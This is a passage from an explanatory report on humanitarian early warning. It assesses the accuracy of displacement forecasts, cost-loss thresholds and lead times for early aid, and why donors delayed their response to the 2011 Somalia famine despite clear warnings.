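Foresight's annual reports are a harder test because the Danish Refugee Council published them before anyone knew the outcome. The forecast rises come from the council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2023* (2023), CSR.dk's *New Report* for 2024 and Arab News' *Why aid agencies are forecasting a sharp rise in forced displacement* for 2025. The outcomes are changes in UNHCR's world total. UNHCR's *Global Trends 2022* (2023) reports a total of 108.4 million at the end of 2022. The total rose to just over 117 million a year later and 123.2 million at the end of 2024.

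| Year | Forecast change | Actual change | Foresight's error | No-change error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | +1.9 million | about +9 million | 7 million | 9 million |
| 2024 | +3.7 million | about +6 million | 2 million | 6 million |
| 2025 | +4.2 million | −5.4 million | 9.6 million | 5.4 million |

Foresight's average error was just over 6 million people, and the no-change forecast's was just under 7 million. The comparison is rough because Foresight covers countries with about nine-tenths of the world's displaced people, while UNHCR counts all of them. A difference this small over only three years is weak evidence that either method is better.

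The 2023 report, published in March, named four countries where displacement would probably rise by more than 200,000: Afghanistan, the Democratic Republic of Congo, Mozambique and Myanmar. Foresight also covered Sudan, which was not one of the four, and war broke out there in April. About 3.5 million people had fled their homes in Sudan by the time the Danish Refugee Council published *Global Displacement Forecast update shows a significant increase in displacement* later that year. The update forecast a rise of 6.2 million outside Sudan by the end of 2024, compared with 5.4 million for all countries in the March forecast. The number of displaced people worldwide rose by almost 15 million over the two years.

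Foresight did best in 2024. The council expected Sudan, Myanmar and Burkina Faso to account for most of the increase. UNHCR counted 3.5 million more displaced Sudanese at the end of the year than at the start, nearly as many as Foresight had forecast for all its countries combined. The forecast was right about Sudan, but the war there had already been going on for almost a year.

The same report forecast another 3.1 million for 2025, which would have put the total 6.8 million higher than at the end of 2023. The actual totals at the end of 2023 and 2025 were within a million of each other, so a forecast of no change over those two years would have been nearly correct.

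The 2025 forecast got the direction of change wrong, and Foresight's incomplete coverage can't explain the error. If the number of displaced people had risen by 4.2 million in the countries Foresight covers while falling by 5.4 million worldwide, it would have had to fall by 9.6 million in all other countries, from a total of roughly 12 million.

Returns explain much of the gap. UNHCR counted 14.7 million people who went back to their country or place of origin in 2025, about 4.9 million (50 percent) more than in 2024. If Foresight's forecast was consistent with returns continuing at the 2024 rate, the increase accounts for about half of the 9.6 million. The rest could be because fewer people fled than Foresight forecast, or because the records changed. IDMC reports that data became scarcer or came from different sources in 15 percent of countries, and that nearly three-quarters of the countries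 with people internally displaced by conflict had no up-to-date figures at the end of the year.

About 1.9 million of the returning refugees were Afghans. Most went back because Iran and Pakistan had changed their policies, and UNHCR judged most of these returns to be involuntary. Five years earlier, Foresight's developers had written in its model card that the model did not directly account for factors such as changing border policies.

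But a lower total doesn't have to mean less work for an aid agency. A refugee whom Iran sends back to Afghanistan leaves the count but may arrive with no home or job. Sudan is another example. Foresight attributed nearly a third of the 6.7 million rise forecast for 2025 and 2026 to Sudan, or about two million people. In 2025 alone, more than 950,000 people fled Sudan and IDMC recorded 1.7 million conflict movements inside it, though some people may appear in both figures. Sudan's total probably still fell, because 3.6 million people returned to their homes.

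The forecast of 4.2 million was for the change in the total number of displaced people, and it was far too pessimistic about 2025. Someone who misread it as a forecast of new movement would have been far too optimistic, because almost 5.4 million people fled across borders that year and many more fled within their countries.

The council's forecast of another 2.5 million displaced people for 2026 can't be checked until UNHCR publishes its next annual count. In April 2026 the council issued a new forecast of a 4.2 million rise by the end of 2027. It used data up to the end of 2025 and left out the new war in the Middle East, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Aid group warns forced displacements to soar by 4.2 million by 2027* (2026). UNHCR estimated that the war had temporarily displaced up to 3.2 million people in Iran by the end of March, and that about one million people were displaced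 in Lebanon. Together these figures about equal the two-year rise that Foresight forecast for all its countries. The Danish Refugee Council's *Global Displacement Forecast 2026* (2026) lists neither Iran nor Lebanon among those countries. Even so, UNHCR estimated that the world total was still 117 to 118 million at the end of April.

### Forecasting the flow itself

A model can also forecast movement directly. *An Early Warning Model for Forced Displacement* (Henningsen, 2025) does this for refugees and asylum-seekers leaving 219 countries and territories. The model, built at UNHCR, gives the probabilities of three outcomes in a given month: a sudden increase to a flow above a set level, a flow above that level without a sudden increase, and a flow below it. Henningsen tried four levels, from 2,000 to 25,000 people a year, and converted each to a monthly figure.

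The displacement model's inputs include forecasts from Conflict Forecast, so if that system fails to predict a new war, the model may miss the people who flee it. The table shows the model's Brier scores (lower is better) in tests on March to June 2024.

| Level, in people per year | 1 month ahead | 3 months ahead | 6 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.16 |
| 5,000 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
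| 10,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 25,000 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |

Henningsen concludes that larger movements leave clearer signals, and that the model can warn of them up to six months ahead. The first conclusion may be right, but Brier scores also tend to improve as events become rarer. A forecaster who cannot tell one case from another, and so always forecasts the event's overall frequency, scores 0.21 when the event happens in 30 percent of cases and 0.09 when it happens in 10 percent. Fewer countries pass the higher levels, so this rarity probably explains at least part of the improvement in the table.

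The model easily beats a rule that always predicts the most common outcome. Henningsen does not compare the model with a forecast that each country will stay in its current category, which would be much harder to beat.

Such a forecast would miss sudden increases, which the model is also weaker at predicting. They make up only about 3 percent of cases at the lowest level, or six or seven countries a month, so four months of tests would have included only about 26. The model can still pick them out to some extent. Given one case with a particular outcome and one without, it assigns the higher probability to the first at least 79 percent of the time.

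The probabilities are less reliable. One month ahead, at the lowest level, the predicted chance of a sudden increase differed from the actual frequency by 10 percentage points on average, a large error for something that happens 3 percent of the time. When the model predicted a chance of 30 to 50 percent, sudden increases followed less often than that. Henningsen also seems to have used the test data to adjust the probabilities, so they could be further off in real use. She advises combining the model with local knowledge and not letting it trigger aid automatically.

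### What a precise number tells a user

IOM, the UN migration agency, also forecasts new movement. Its *Drought displaces nearly 62,000 in Somalia as climate shocks intensify* (2026), published in April, counted the people displaced in five districts since the start of the year. It projected that drought would displace nearly 125,000 more between April and June, even with normal or better rains.

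Somalia has 90 districts. Arab News' *Drought displaces tens of thousands in Somalia* cites a national figure of around 300,000 from Brian Kelly, an IOM official. A user would therefore need to know which area the projection of 125,000 covers. If it covers the five districts, it is twice the number of people drought had displaced there so far in 2026. If it covers the whole country, it is less than half of Kelly's estimate and implies that displacement would slow down.

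The outcome is also unclear. *Between drought and flood* (2026), a Norwegian Refugee Council briefing, reports that drought had displaced more than 500,000 people in Somalia in 2026 by about the middle of the year. Subtracting Kelly's 300,000 leaves over 200,000 for the following months, far more than IOM projected. But by another humanitarian count, there were about 475,000 drought displacements in the first quarter alone, and subtracting that figure instead leaves as few as 25,000, a fifth of the projection.

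Giving the forecast as an exact number of people would not have helped anyone, because the two starting figures differ by 175,000 people. The extra digits would come from the model's arithmetic rather than better knowledge of Somalia. A range would be more useful to an agency deciding how many tents to buy, provided IOM also named the districts, the dates and the count it would check the result against.

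## Decide how likely and how early is enough to act

An aid agency with a good forecast knows roughly how likely a crisis is, but to decide whether to buy tents, it also needs to consider what they cost, how much harm they would prevent and whether they can arrive in time.

### When acting pays

The decision involves four quantities:

- p, the probability of a crisis;
- L, the loss if the crisis comes and nobody has acted early;
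- e, the share of that loss that early action would prevent;
- C, the cost of acting.

The agency pays C whether or not the crisis comes. If it does come, having acted saves L × e. This happens with probability p, so the average saving is p × L × e, and acting pays when

p × L × e > C, which is the same as p > C / (L × e).

Suppose a drought would do $100 million of damage, and $10 million of early aid would prevent half of it. Acting then pays whenever the probability of drought is above 10 / (100 × 0.5), or 20 percent.

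When the threshold is this low, most actions can look wasteful. The table shows what happens if the agency acts on 100 calibrated forecasts at each probability.

| Forecast | Crises | Spending | Loss prevented | Actions with no crisis after them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | $1,000m | $500m | 90 |
| 20% | 20 | $1,000m | $1,000m | 80 |
| 30% | 30 | $1,000m | $1,500m | 70 |

When the chance of a crisis is exactly 20 percent, the agency breaks even, and no crisis occurs after four out of five of its actions. At 30 percent, it prevents $500 million more in losses than it spends over 100 actions, but no crisis occurs after 70 of them. An auditor who looked only at those 70 would conclude that the agency had wasted $700 million.

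*Forecast-based financing* (Coughlan de Perez, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2015) applies a similar rule to floods, using the share of past warnings that came true. In a trial in England and Wales, flooding followed nine of 36 advisories, so emergency services that acted on every advisory would have been right 25 percent of the time. That is enough to justify any action that costs less than a quarter of the loss it prevents.

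Precision can also replace p for other systems that issue warnings without probabilities. FEWS NET's 71 percent precision for new food crises would justify even quite expensive aid. A conflict model whose local warnings are right 7 percent of the time would justify only cheap steps, such as asking local staff what they are seeing.

### What overconfidence does to the decision

The rule fails if the probabilities are wrong. An overconfident model gives probabilities that are too close to 0 or 100 percent, so the agency may act when it should not, or fail to act when it should.

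Suppose a model gives a 30 percent chance of drought in each of 100 cases, and only 10 droughts follow. The agency acts every time, spending $1,000 million to prevent $500 million of losses. In another 100 cases the model gives a 5 percent chance, so the agency does nothing, and 25 droughts follow. Acting would have cost $1,000 million and prevented $1,250 million of losses, so the agency missed a net saving of $250 million.

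Other errors do no harm. If the model gives 90 percent when the true chance is 60 percent, the agency is still right to act, because both figures are above its threshold of 20 percent. But if the aid cost $40 million instead of $10 million, the threshold would be 80 percent, and the same error would lead the agency to spend money it should have kept.

An agency therefore needs good calibration mainly around its own threshold. If it has enough past forecasts, it can correct the model's probabilities. For example, if droughts followed only a tenth of the 30 percent forecasts, it should treat the next one as 10 percent. The higher probabilities that Henningsen's displacement model gave for a sudden increase were too high, so they may need a similar correction. Without it, an agency that acts at 30 percent would probably do so too often.

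### Accuracy improves while options run out

Forecasts usually get better as the event approaches, but acting on them becomes less effective. Early in a drought, for example, an agency can buy some of a herder's animals while they are still healthy. The herder gets a decent price and can use the money to keep the rest of the herd alive. If the agency waits until later in the drought, the animals are weak and the price has collapsed.

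Late aid can also be almost useless. *Famine Early Warning and Early Action* (Bailey, 2012), written for the London policy institute Chatham House, describes agencies in the Horn of Africa that delivered fodder when the pasture was already recovering and seeds after the rains had passed.

The best time to act is therefore often before the forecast is most accurate. Suppose 20 of 100 districts will have a drought, with the same costs and losses as before. The figures are invented, but the pattern is realistic.

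| Agency acts | Warnings | Warnings that come true | Share of loss prevented | Net saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ahead | 40 | 14 | 60% | $440m |
| 3 months ahead | 25 | 15 | 50% | $500m |
| 1 month ahead | 20 | 17 | 20% | $140m |

The forecasts made one month ahead have the best precision and recall, but they are worth the least.

*Assessing time, cost and quality trade-offs in forecast-based action for floods* (Bischiniotis, van den Hurk and colleagues, 2019) applies real flood forecasts for the Nile in Uganda to a simplified case in which workers respond to a warning by building a ring of sandbags around an area. The number of floods correctly forecast mostly held steady up to four days ahead and then fell. For small floods, the workers needed about four days to finish the ring, and warnings were most valuable four to five days ahead. Medium floods required a higher wall, and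 the best lead time was seven days. In both cases, it was best to start about as late as the workers could while still finishing in time.

The study covered only 21 small floods and 16 medium ones. It also checked the forecasts against the forecasting model's own estimate of the river's flow, so the forecasts may look more accurate than they were.

### How long aid takes to arrive

Food aid takes much longer to deliver than sandbags. GAO's *International Food Aid* (2014), a report by the US Congress's audit office, measured how long American emergency food took to reach the World Food Programme (WFP), the UN's food aid agency. It counted the time from the request until the food reached the port or the country, so families waited longer than the reported times. WFP gives more recent average times for food it buys itself, and Bailey cites estimates of how long it takes to start programmes that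 help herders.

The table compares these times with forecast horizons of three and eight months. Three months is the shorter of Conflict Forecast's two horizons, and eight months is the furthest ahead that FEWS NET forecasts.

| Form of aid | Time needed | If begun 3 months ahead | If begun 8 months ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| US food, standard shipping | 135 days | 6 weeks late | 3½ months early |
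| US food, from stocks stored in advance | 102 days | 11 days late | 4½ months early |
| Food WFP buys when it needs it | 3½ months | 2 weeks late | 4½ months early |
| Food WFP has bought in advance | 33 days | 8 weeks early | 7 months early |
| Programme for herders, nothing prepared | 3–5 months | up to 2 months late | 3–5 months early |
| The same programme, with groundwork done | days or weeks | about 2 months early or more | about 7 months early or more |

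Cash doesn't have to be shipped, so how fast it arrives depends on whether the agency already has the money, a list of recipients and a way to pay them. WFP shortens the wait for money by lending to its own operations before donors confirm their contributions. It released almost $1.3 billion this way in 2025, partly to buy food early and start cash transfers.

Eight months is enough for everything in the table, but a user will often have less. FEWS NET publishes its main outlooks in February, June and October. The February outlook runs to September. If analysts first foresee a September crisis in the June outlook, only three months remain, and food sent by standard shipping will arrive in late October. FEWS NET's monthly updates may reveal the danger sooner. The IPC report on Kenya came out seven weeks before the period it covered, which left time only for food WFP had already bought or a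 programme that was ready to start.

A longer forecast doesn't necessarily solve this. VIEWS forecasts conflict three years ahead, which is enough time to ship supplies, but conflict models are poor at predicting when a new war will start.

### Cheap steps early, expensive ones later

An agency can ease the trade-off between forecast accuracy and time to act by responding in stages. It takes cheap steps on an early, uncertain forecast and saves the expensive ones for a later, more accurate forecast.

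In the example of 100 districts, suppose the agency spends $1 million in each of the 40 districts warned six months ahead, to draw up lists of recipients and move food closer. It then sends the full $10 million of aid to each of the 20 districts warned one month ahead. Seventeen of those 20 have a real drought. In the 13 that were prepared, the aid still prevents 60 percent of the loss, and in the other four it prevents 20 percent. The agency spends $240 million and prevents $860 million of losses. The net saving is $620 million, more than it could achieve by acting on any single date.

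The Red Cross did something similar in West Africa in 2008. When a seasonal forecast predicted unusually heavy rain, its regional office bought relief supplies in advance. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues report that when floods came, supplies were available in about two days instead of about 40. Bailey (2013), in *Managing Famine Risk*, reports that by buying food in advance, WFP had a supply line to the Sahel six months before the 2012 hunger crisis peaked.

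Some preparation costs very little. Agencies that worked with herders in the Horn of Africa listed every task involved in starting a programme and found that they could do most of them before they had any funding. Starting a programme could then take days or weeks instead of three to five months.

Storing food is more expensive. In 2012 USAID paid about $8 million for warehouses and $13 million to ship food onwards from the overseas ones. It also generally paid more for the food it stored in the United States. GAO estimated that storing food shortened delivery times to WFP by 28 days on average, after allowing for differences between shipments, and to other organisations by more than two months. The USAID Office of Inspector General (2026) repeats USAID's own, higher figure of three months.

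A false alarm wastes little of this food, because the agency can send it to another country. USAID also redirected ships bound for its warehouses, which saved about two months. An agency that buys tents for one district and stores them there does not have this flexibility.

Bischiniotis and colleagues also modelled acting in stages. In their example, an agency trains volunteers 14 days before a possible flood, and the volunteers can later place sandbags faster and more cheaply. They conclude that even an uncertain early forecast can be valuable if a better one follows. But this result depends partly on their assumption about how much the training would help.

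### What early action saves in a drought

The case for acting early in a drought depends heavily on how much cheaper early action is than an emergency response. Bailey's 2012 report uses estimates that Cabot Venton and colleagues made for the UK's aid ministry. They compared early and late responses in two areas over 20 years, assuming a drought every five years. Early action included buying food in advance, buying animals from herders, and providing feed and veterinary care. The last row of the table applies the cost rule to their figures for a single drought.

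| | Wajir, Kenya | Southern Ethiopia |
|---|---|---|
| People helped | 367,000 | 2.8 million |
| One emergency response | $257m | $1,614m |
| One early response | $85m | $209m |
| Saving over 20 years | $392m | $3,066m |
| Probability above which acting early pays | 33% | 13% |

Bailey concludes that donors could respond to three false alarms in Wajir and eight in Southern Ethiopia before spending as much as one emergency response costs. These figures are slightly too high because they leave out the cost of responding early to the real drought. With that cost included, donors can afford two false alarms per drought in Wajir and six in Southern Ethiopia.

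These thresholds hold only if early action makes the emergency response unnecessary. If half of the emergency response were still needed, they would double to 66 and 26 percent. But an agency may be able to stop spending when the rains arrive, so a false alarm may cost less than a full early response. The comparison also covers only what aid agencies spend, and counting the lives that early action saves would lower the thresholds.

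### What prevention returns in conflict

The estimates for conflict are much higher. Mueller, Rauh and colleagues (2024), in *The Urgency of Conflict Prevention*, an International Monetary Fund (IMF) working paper, estimate that each dollar spent on prevention returns $26 to $75 in countries without recent violence. The estimated return is as high as $103 in high-risk countries with recent violence, and $27 in countries with intense violence.

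The estimates come from a simulation with four steps:

1. Sort countries into 12 stages of risk, from stable peace to intense war, using predictions from Mueller and Rauh's own Conflict Forecast.
2. Count how often countries moved from each stage to every other between 2000 and 2023.
3. Give each stage a cost. In the most violent stage, for example, the economy shrinks by 9.2 percent a year. Each death counts as a loss of $900,000.
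4. Assume that a preventive policy makes moves towards peace slightly more likely and moves towards war slightly less likely, and add up the savings in all future years, discounted by 4 percent a year.

The results are high partly because wars recur. A government that prevents the first war may also prevent later ones, so L is much larger than the cost of one war. An earlier estimate, which did not model this cycle as fully, was $16 per dollar.

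But the results also depend on generous assumptions. The first is that prevention in a peaceful country costs about $3 per person a year. One policy that Mueller and colleagues consider, improving a government's budget balance by 1.5 percent of GDP, would cost about $10 per person in Chad and $100 in Libya if donors paid for it with grants. At a return of $26 per dollar, prevention costs more than it saves once it exceeds $78 per person, assuming the more expensive policy works no better. Mueller and colleagues reply that the grants would have other benefits.

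The simulation also assumes that the policies work some of the time, in 5 percent of cases in the main scenario. Some evidence supports this assumption. Conflict deaths fell by an average of 9 percent after government budgets improved much more than expected, which is about the effect the simulation produces when policies are effective in 10 percent of cases. But Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to show that the budgets caused the fall.

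Much of the benefit comes from economic growth. Without that benefit, and if policies are effective in only 2 percent of cases and intervening during a war is very expensive, prevention pays in just four of the 12 stages. These include only one of the two stages in which a country has long been at peace but is at high risk.

Finally, the simulation assumes that governments can start a policy within three months of a forecast. This is plausible for sending a mediator but much less so for building a tax system.

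The estimates are also weak evidence for the value of forecasting new wars, because the $26 return is for countries at very low risk. If prevention returned that much even there, governments should fund it almost everywhere, and they would need forecasts mainly to decide where to spend the most.

### When the numbers are missing

Agencies rarely know e, because few have compared districts that received early aid with similar ones that did not. In *Bridging forecast verification and humanitarian decisions*, Lopez, Coughlan de Perez and colleagues recommend checking that a threshold holds for all plausible costs and losses. In the drought example, if early aid might prevent anything from 25 to 75 percent of the loss, the threshold lies between 13 and 40 percent. A forecast above 40 percent then justifies acting for any value of e in that range, and a forecast below 13 percent does not for any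 of them. The agency needs a better estimate of e only if the forecast falls between 13 and 40 percent.

Some losses are also hard to express in money. The $900,000 per death in the IMF paper is an average from research on how much people pay to avoid risk, and a different figure would change the results. An agency can avoid putting a price on a death by calculating the cost per life saved. If $1 million of water purification tablets would prevent 100 deaths in a cholera epidemic, and the chance of an epidemic is 10 percent, the tablets would save 10 lives on average, at $100,000 each. The agency can then ask whether the same money would save more lives elsewhere.

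That question matters even when every loss can be valued in money, because the rule only compares acting with doing nothing. At a 30 percent chance of drought, early aid prevents an average of $1.50 of loss per dollar spent. If feeding people who are already hungry prevents $3 of loss per dollar, an agency with a fixed budget should do that first.

### Whether false alarms wear out trust

A false alarm can cost more than the action itself. Staff have to return supplies to the warehouse, and people may ignore the next warning. If D is this extra cost, acting pays when

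p > (C + D) / (L × e + D).

In the drought example, an extra cost of $5 million raises the threshold from 20 to 27 percent.

In practice, people often want much more certainty than this. Emergency responders in the UK told researchers that if fewer than 70 percent of warnings came true, they could do little beyond raising awareness. An earlier study of flood warnings in Uganda, described by Bischiniotis and colleagues, used thresholds at which fewer than half of the alarms were false. Such caution would be justified only if false alarms did a lot of harm through lost trust. In the drought example, where acting costs $10 million, a threshold of 50 percent would make sense only if each false alarm did a further $30 million of harm, and a threshold of 70 percent only if it did about $83 million.

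There is little evidence that false-alarm fatigue, where people ignore warnings because earlier ones proved wrong, does so much harm. Coughlan de Perez and colleagues describe a 1998 case in southern Africa, where forecasters expected El Niño to bring drought. Farmers planted less, the drought did not come, and there was a public backlash. Many people had taken a forecast of increased risk for a definite prediction. They also mention the Netherlands, where about 200,000 people left their homes in 1995 and the dykes held. They don't report whether people ignored later warnings in either case. The African case is better evidence that forecasters should state the probability clearly.

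Coughlan de Perez and colleagues point out that a missed crisis can also destroy trust. An agency that raises its threshold to avoid false alarms will miss more crises, so it may not end up more trusted. The researchers suggest adding a term to the rule to account for how each false alarm or success changes people's confidence, but they don't estimate its value.

Some loss of trust is reasonable, because a run of false alarms is evidence about the model. If a calibrated model forecasts a 20 percent chance of crisis each time an agency acts, five independent actions in a row will all be false alarms 33 percent of the time, and ten in a row will be 11 percent of the time. If the true chance is only 5 percent, ten false alarms in a row will happen 60 percent of the time. Five in a row are therefore weak evidence against the model, but ten are a good reason to check it. An agency can show donors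 these figures before it first acts, so they don't withdraw funding after the third false alarm.

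## Find out what stops a warning from being acted on

An agency can have a good forecast, a sensible threshold and enough time, and still respond late or not at all. Researchers call this the warning-response gap. The best-documented case is the famine in southern Somalia in 2011, which killed about 258,000 people after 11 months of warnings.

### Somalia in 2010 and 2011

The timeline below combines *The 2011 Famine in Somalia* (Seal and Bailey, 2013), Bailey's 2012 Chatham House report, and ENN's *Dangerous delay in responding to Horn of Africa early warnings of drought*, which summarises a report by Oxfam and Save the Children. La Niña, in the first row, is a cooling of the Pacific that often brings drought to East Africa.

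| Date | Warning or event | Response |
|---|---|---|
| August 2010 | Forecasters confirm La Niña and begin to warn of a crisis | – |
| November 2010 | Forecasts of poor rains for October to December | The UN appeals for $530m for Somalia |
| December 2010 | A regional working group calls for "preemptive action" | Donors in Kenya meet, and many agencies start small programmes |
| 15 March 2011 | FEWS NET warns of localised famine in southern Somalia if its worst case comes true | Funding stays almost flat |
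| May 2011 | The spring rains have failed | Most agencies only now begin to expand their work |
| 20 July 2011 | The UN declares famine in two regions | Donors have given $309m so far |
| 20 August 2011 | Famine is spreading to more areas | Donors have given $625m, and the appeal has passed $1bn |

FEWS NET and a Somali analysis unit run by the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization issued 78 bulletins and gave more than 50 briefings before the famine declaration. Donors gave $316 million in the month after the declaration, more than in the previous seven months.

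Francesco Checchi and Courtland Robinson, who made the estimate of 258,000, put the deaths above normal at about 30,000 a month from May to August 2011. At that rate, some 80,000 of these deaths occurred between the start of May and the declaration.

### Were the warnings too vague?

The March alert predicted famine only if several assumptions came true, and it gave no probability. A donor official told Bailey that FEWS NET's February warning was "not useful to unlock resources". Donors wanted to know how many people would die, but the warnings described failed rains, food prices and the number of people at risk.

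The March alert's main condition was that the spring rains would be poor, and by May they had failed. Any donor who had been waiting for the outcome of the rains then knew it, yet large sums took two more months to arrive. Vague wording may explain some of the delay before May, but little of the delay after that.

FEWS NET's *When early warning is not enough* concludes that preventable emergencies will continue, however good the warnings, unless decision-makers have incentives to act early. FEWS NET is judging its own work, but Seal and Bailey, who had no part in the warnings, also call them timely and robust.

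A forecast of deaths might still have helped. Bailey recommends that warning systems produce one, partly so that donors can measure the success of early aid against it. Without that comparison, donors have little evidence that their aid prevented a famine.

### Why officials wait for certainty

Bailey bases his explanation on a two-day workshop and interviews with 30 people at donors, aid agencies and warning systems. An official who funds aid for a famine that never comes has visibly wasted taxpayers' money, and colleagues can trace the decision to that official. If the official waits and the famine comes, the blame is shared with the many other donors who also waited. One aid worker said that asking officials for early money meant asking them "to put their jobs on the line".

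A small extension of the cost rule shows what this does to the threshold. Let *a* be the damage to an official's career from a false alarm and *b* the damage from a missed crisis. Funding early is the safer choice for the official only when

p × b > (1 − p) × a, which is the same as p > a / (a + b).

If a false alarm would hurt the official four times as much as a missed crisis, the official will wait until the probability passes 80 percent, even though the agency in the earlier drought example should act at 20 percent. Better forecasting won't get the official to act in time unless it produces probabilities above 80 percent early enough. To lower the official's threshold to 20 percent, the employer would have to make a missed crisis hurt the official four times as much as a false alarm.

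Kenya and Ethiopia offer a way to test this explanation. The same rains failed almost as badly there, but al-Shabaab, the Islamist armed group that held much of southern Somalia, did not control the affected areas. Donors were still late. ENN reports that officials in the region knew about the danger early but mostly could not get large sums from their headquarters until malnutrition was dangerously high and the crisis was in the news. So donors had a reason for delay that was unrelated to conditions inside Somalia, and fear of wasting money is a good candidate.

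The jump in funding after 20 July fits too, because the declaration removed the doubt. But the declaration also brought publicity, and the Somali case alone can't show which of the two led donors to give more.

### Counter-terrorism law and access

The United States classed al-Shabaab as a terrorist organisation. Under US law, aid workers risked up to 15 years in prison if their aid ended up with the group, and other donors had similar laws. Funding for south-central Somalia fell by half between 2008 and 2011, mainly because the US withdrew support.

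The World Food Programme (WFP) had left the region in January 2010, after repeated attacks on its staff and a UN finding that armed groups were taking some of its food. Al-Shabaab then banned it from returning. WFP was still formally the "provider of last resort" for food there, and Seal and Bailey found that the other agencies had made no plan to replace it.

These obstacles help to explain why the drought became a famine in Somalia and not in Kenya or Ethiopia. Another difference was that Ethiopia had spent years building a safety net for poor households. The obstacles explain less well why donors increased funding when they did. After the declaration the US partly relaxed its rules, so a government could remove the legal obstacle when it wanted to. Al-Shabaab became stricter and banned another 16 organisations that November, but donors had already doubled their funding.

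Access was also never completely closed. The Red Cross, Médecins Sans Frontières and Islamic charities kept working in al-Shabaab's territory, with some restrictions. Donors could have offered them more money in March. It is hard to say how much more they could have used, because most agencies were running their Somali programmes from offices in Nairobi.

### Politics and publicity

Bailey thinks politics is the main reason warnings aren't acted on. A minister who funds early aid risks criticism for spending money on a crisis that voters can't see. Waiting avoids that criticism, and the minister may later get credit for a rescue if nobody blames them for the delay.

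One of his examples is Ethiopia, where donors responded slowly to the food crisis of 2000 because the country's war with Eritrea frustrated them. In 2003 they responded much faster and gave more. By then the attacks of 11 September 2001 had made Ethiopia an important ally of the US. But the war with Eritrea had also ended, so the two crises differed in more than Ethiopia's value as an ally.

Statistical studies find that political ties affect who gets help, but not in any simple way. A study of US disaster aid from 1964 to 1995 found that foreign policy, including whether the country was an ally, mattered most and that news coverage had only a marginal effect. Another found that donors were more likely to help countries less politically aligned with them.

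News coverage can still be decisive in a particular case. One of Bailey's interviewees remembered that after a crisis appeared in the media, a minister's office called to ask for "something to spend 10 million on by the afternoon". But television needs pictures of suffering, which don't exist while a famine is preventable. Before the 2010 food crisis in Niger, an aid group struggled to persuade a reporter to go, because there was no "dead cattle and cracked earth" to film.

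In Somalia, Western governments prioritized keeping aid away from al-Shabaab, and publicity in July 2011 made that policy harder to defend. Bailey also mentions the possibility that donors deliberately withheld aid to weaken the group, but he calls it unproven.

### Slow procedures

The UN published its 2011 appeal in November 2010, but agencies had assessed needs in September, before the autumn rains failed. The appeal didn't include the forecasts, and the UN didn't fully revise it until the end of July 2011. By 20 July, donors had supplied 58 percent of the $530 million requested. Full funding would have given the agencies about half of what they were requesting a month later.

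Inside the agencies, staff in the region had to persuade headquarters, often by email, and it wasn't always clear who could make the decision. In one agency, national staff delayed raising the alarm because they thought an emergency response would put them over budget and didn't know the agency had other funds for it. Oxfam and Save the Children, whose own report criticises the delay, didn't make the crisis an organisation-wide priority until the end of June and early July.

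Procedures can't be the main reason the donors delayed, because the same donors found $316 million in a month once they wanted to. Procedures better explain why the appeal stayed so low, but politics played a part there too. Seal and Bailey report that agencies didn't ask for more because they thought it unrealistic, given the donors' policies.

### Is famine a political choice?

Seal and Bailey list five conditions that agencies need in order to respond to a warning in time:

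- **presence:** the agency or its partners already work in the area;
- **access:** they can reach the people in need, usually because all the armed groups accept them;
- **funding:** they can get enough money soon enough;
- **operational capacity:** they have the staff and supplies;
- **legal protection:** they can work without fear of prosecution.

None of the five is about the quality of the forecast. The list is useful before a crisis, when an agency can check whether its staff could legally work in a district or whether it has a partner there. But it doesn't fully explain a failure. "Adequate funding" was missing in 2011 because donors chose not to give it, and the list doesn't cover their reasons.

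Alex de Waal, who has written several histories of famine, goes further and argues that modern famines are political acts, in which someone starves people or accepts their starvation in pursuit of something else. On this view, better information can't prevent famine, because the people responsible already know. Much of what happened in Somalia fits this argument. Al-Shabaab taxed farmers and reportedly stopped people from leaving, and according to Seal and Bailey, attempts to blockade its territory made famine more likely.

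The economist Amartya Sen observed that famines don't occur in functioning democracies with a free press, because their governments have to answer to voters and journalists. Most of the donors in 2011 were democracies with a free press, but the people starving in Somalia could not vote in those countries' elections. Donor governments don't face the same pressure over a famine abroad unless the news media in their own countries cover it.

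Information can sometimes help, however. Donations doubled within a month of the famine declaration. A warning can persuade a government that is neglecting a crisis, as the donors were, but it is far less likely to persuade an armed group that is causing hunger deliberately.

### Somalia in 2017 and 2022

Somalia has come close to famine twice since then. In January 2017 FEWS NET and the FAO's unit warned that famine was possible that year. Donors responded within weeks. By mid-year agencies were supplying food or cash to about three million people a month, and no famine followed.

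In September 2022, during the longest drought in decades, the IPC projected famine in two districts, Baidoa and Burhakaba, between October and December. Aid expanded, and the IPC never classified either district as in famine. Calling the famine "averted" could mislead, because researchers later estimated that about 43,000 more people than normal died in Somalia that year, half of them children under five. That was a sixth of the toll in 2010–12, even though more rainy seasons had failed this time.

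The table compares the years by Seal and Bailey's conditions.

| Condition | 2011 | 2017 and 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | WFP absent from the south | WFP and many others working in the main southern towns |
| Access | Al-Shabaab controls most of the south and bans major agencies | Al-Shabaab has lost the main towns but still blocks aid in much of the countryside |
| Funding | Mostly after the declaration | Early in 2017; slow at first in 2022, then large |
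| Capacity | Programmes run from Nairobi | More local partners, and cash sent by mobile phone |
| Legal protection | Fear of US prosecution | Lower risk, after the US eased its rules |

The warnings of 2011 were already clear, so better forecasts can't explain the difference. Access probably mattered a great deal. In 2017 and 2022, hungry people could walk out of al-Shabaab's territory to Baidoa and find aid agencies there, but in 2011 al-Shabaab controlled Baidoa. Many donors and agencies also remembered 2011 and did not want to repeat it, which may have made it politically harder to wait.

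But all five conditions had improved, so we can't tell from three crises which improvement saved the most lives. Luck also helped, because the spring rains of 2017 were less bad than forecasters had feared.

### Sudan and Gaza

In June 2024 the IPC warned that 14 areas of Sudan were at risk of famine. Five weeks later its reviewers confirmed famine in Zamzam, a camp for displaced people in Darfur, and in November 2025 they confirmed it in two cities, El Fasher and Kadugli. People in El Fasher were starving because an armed force had besieged the city for about 18 months and was keeping food out.

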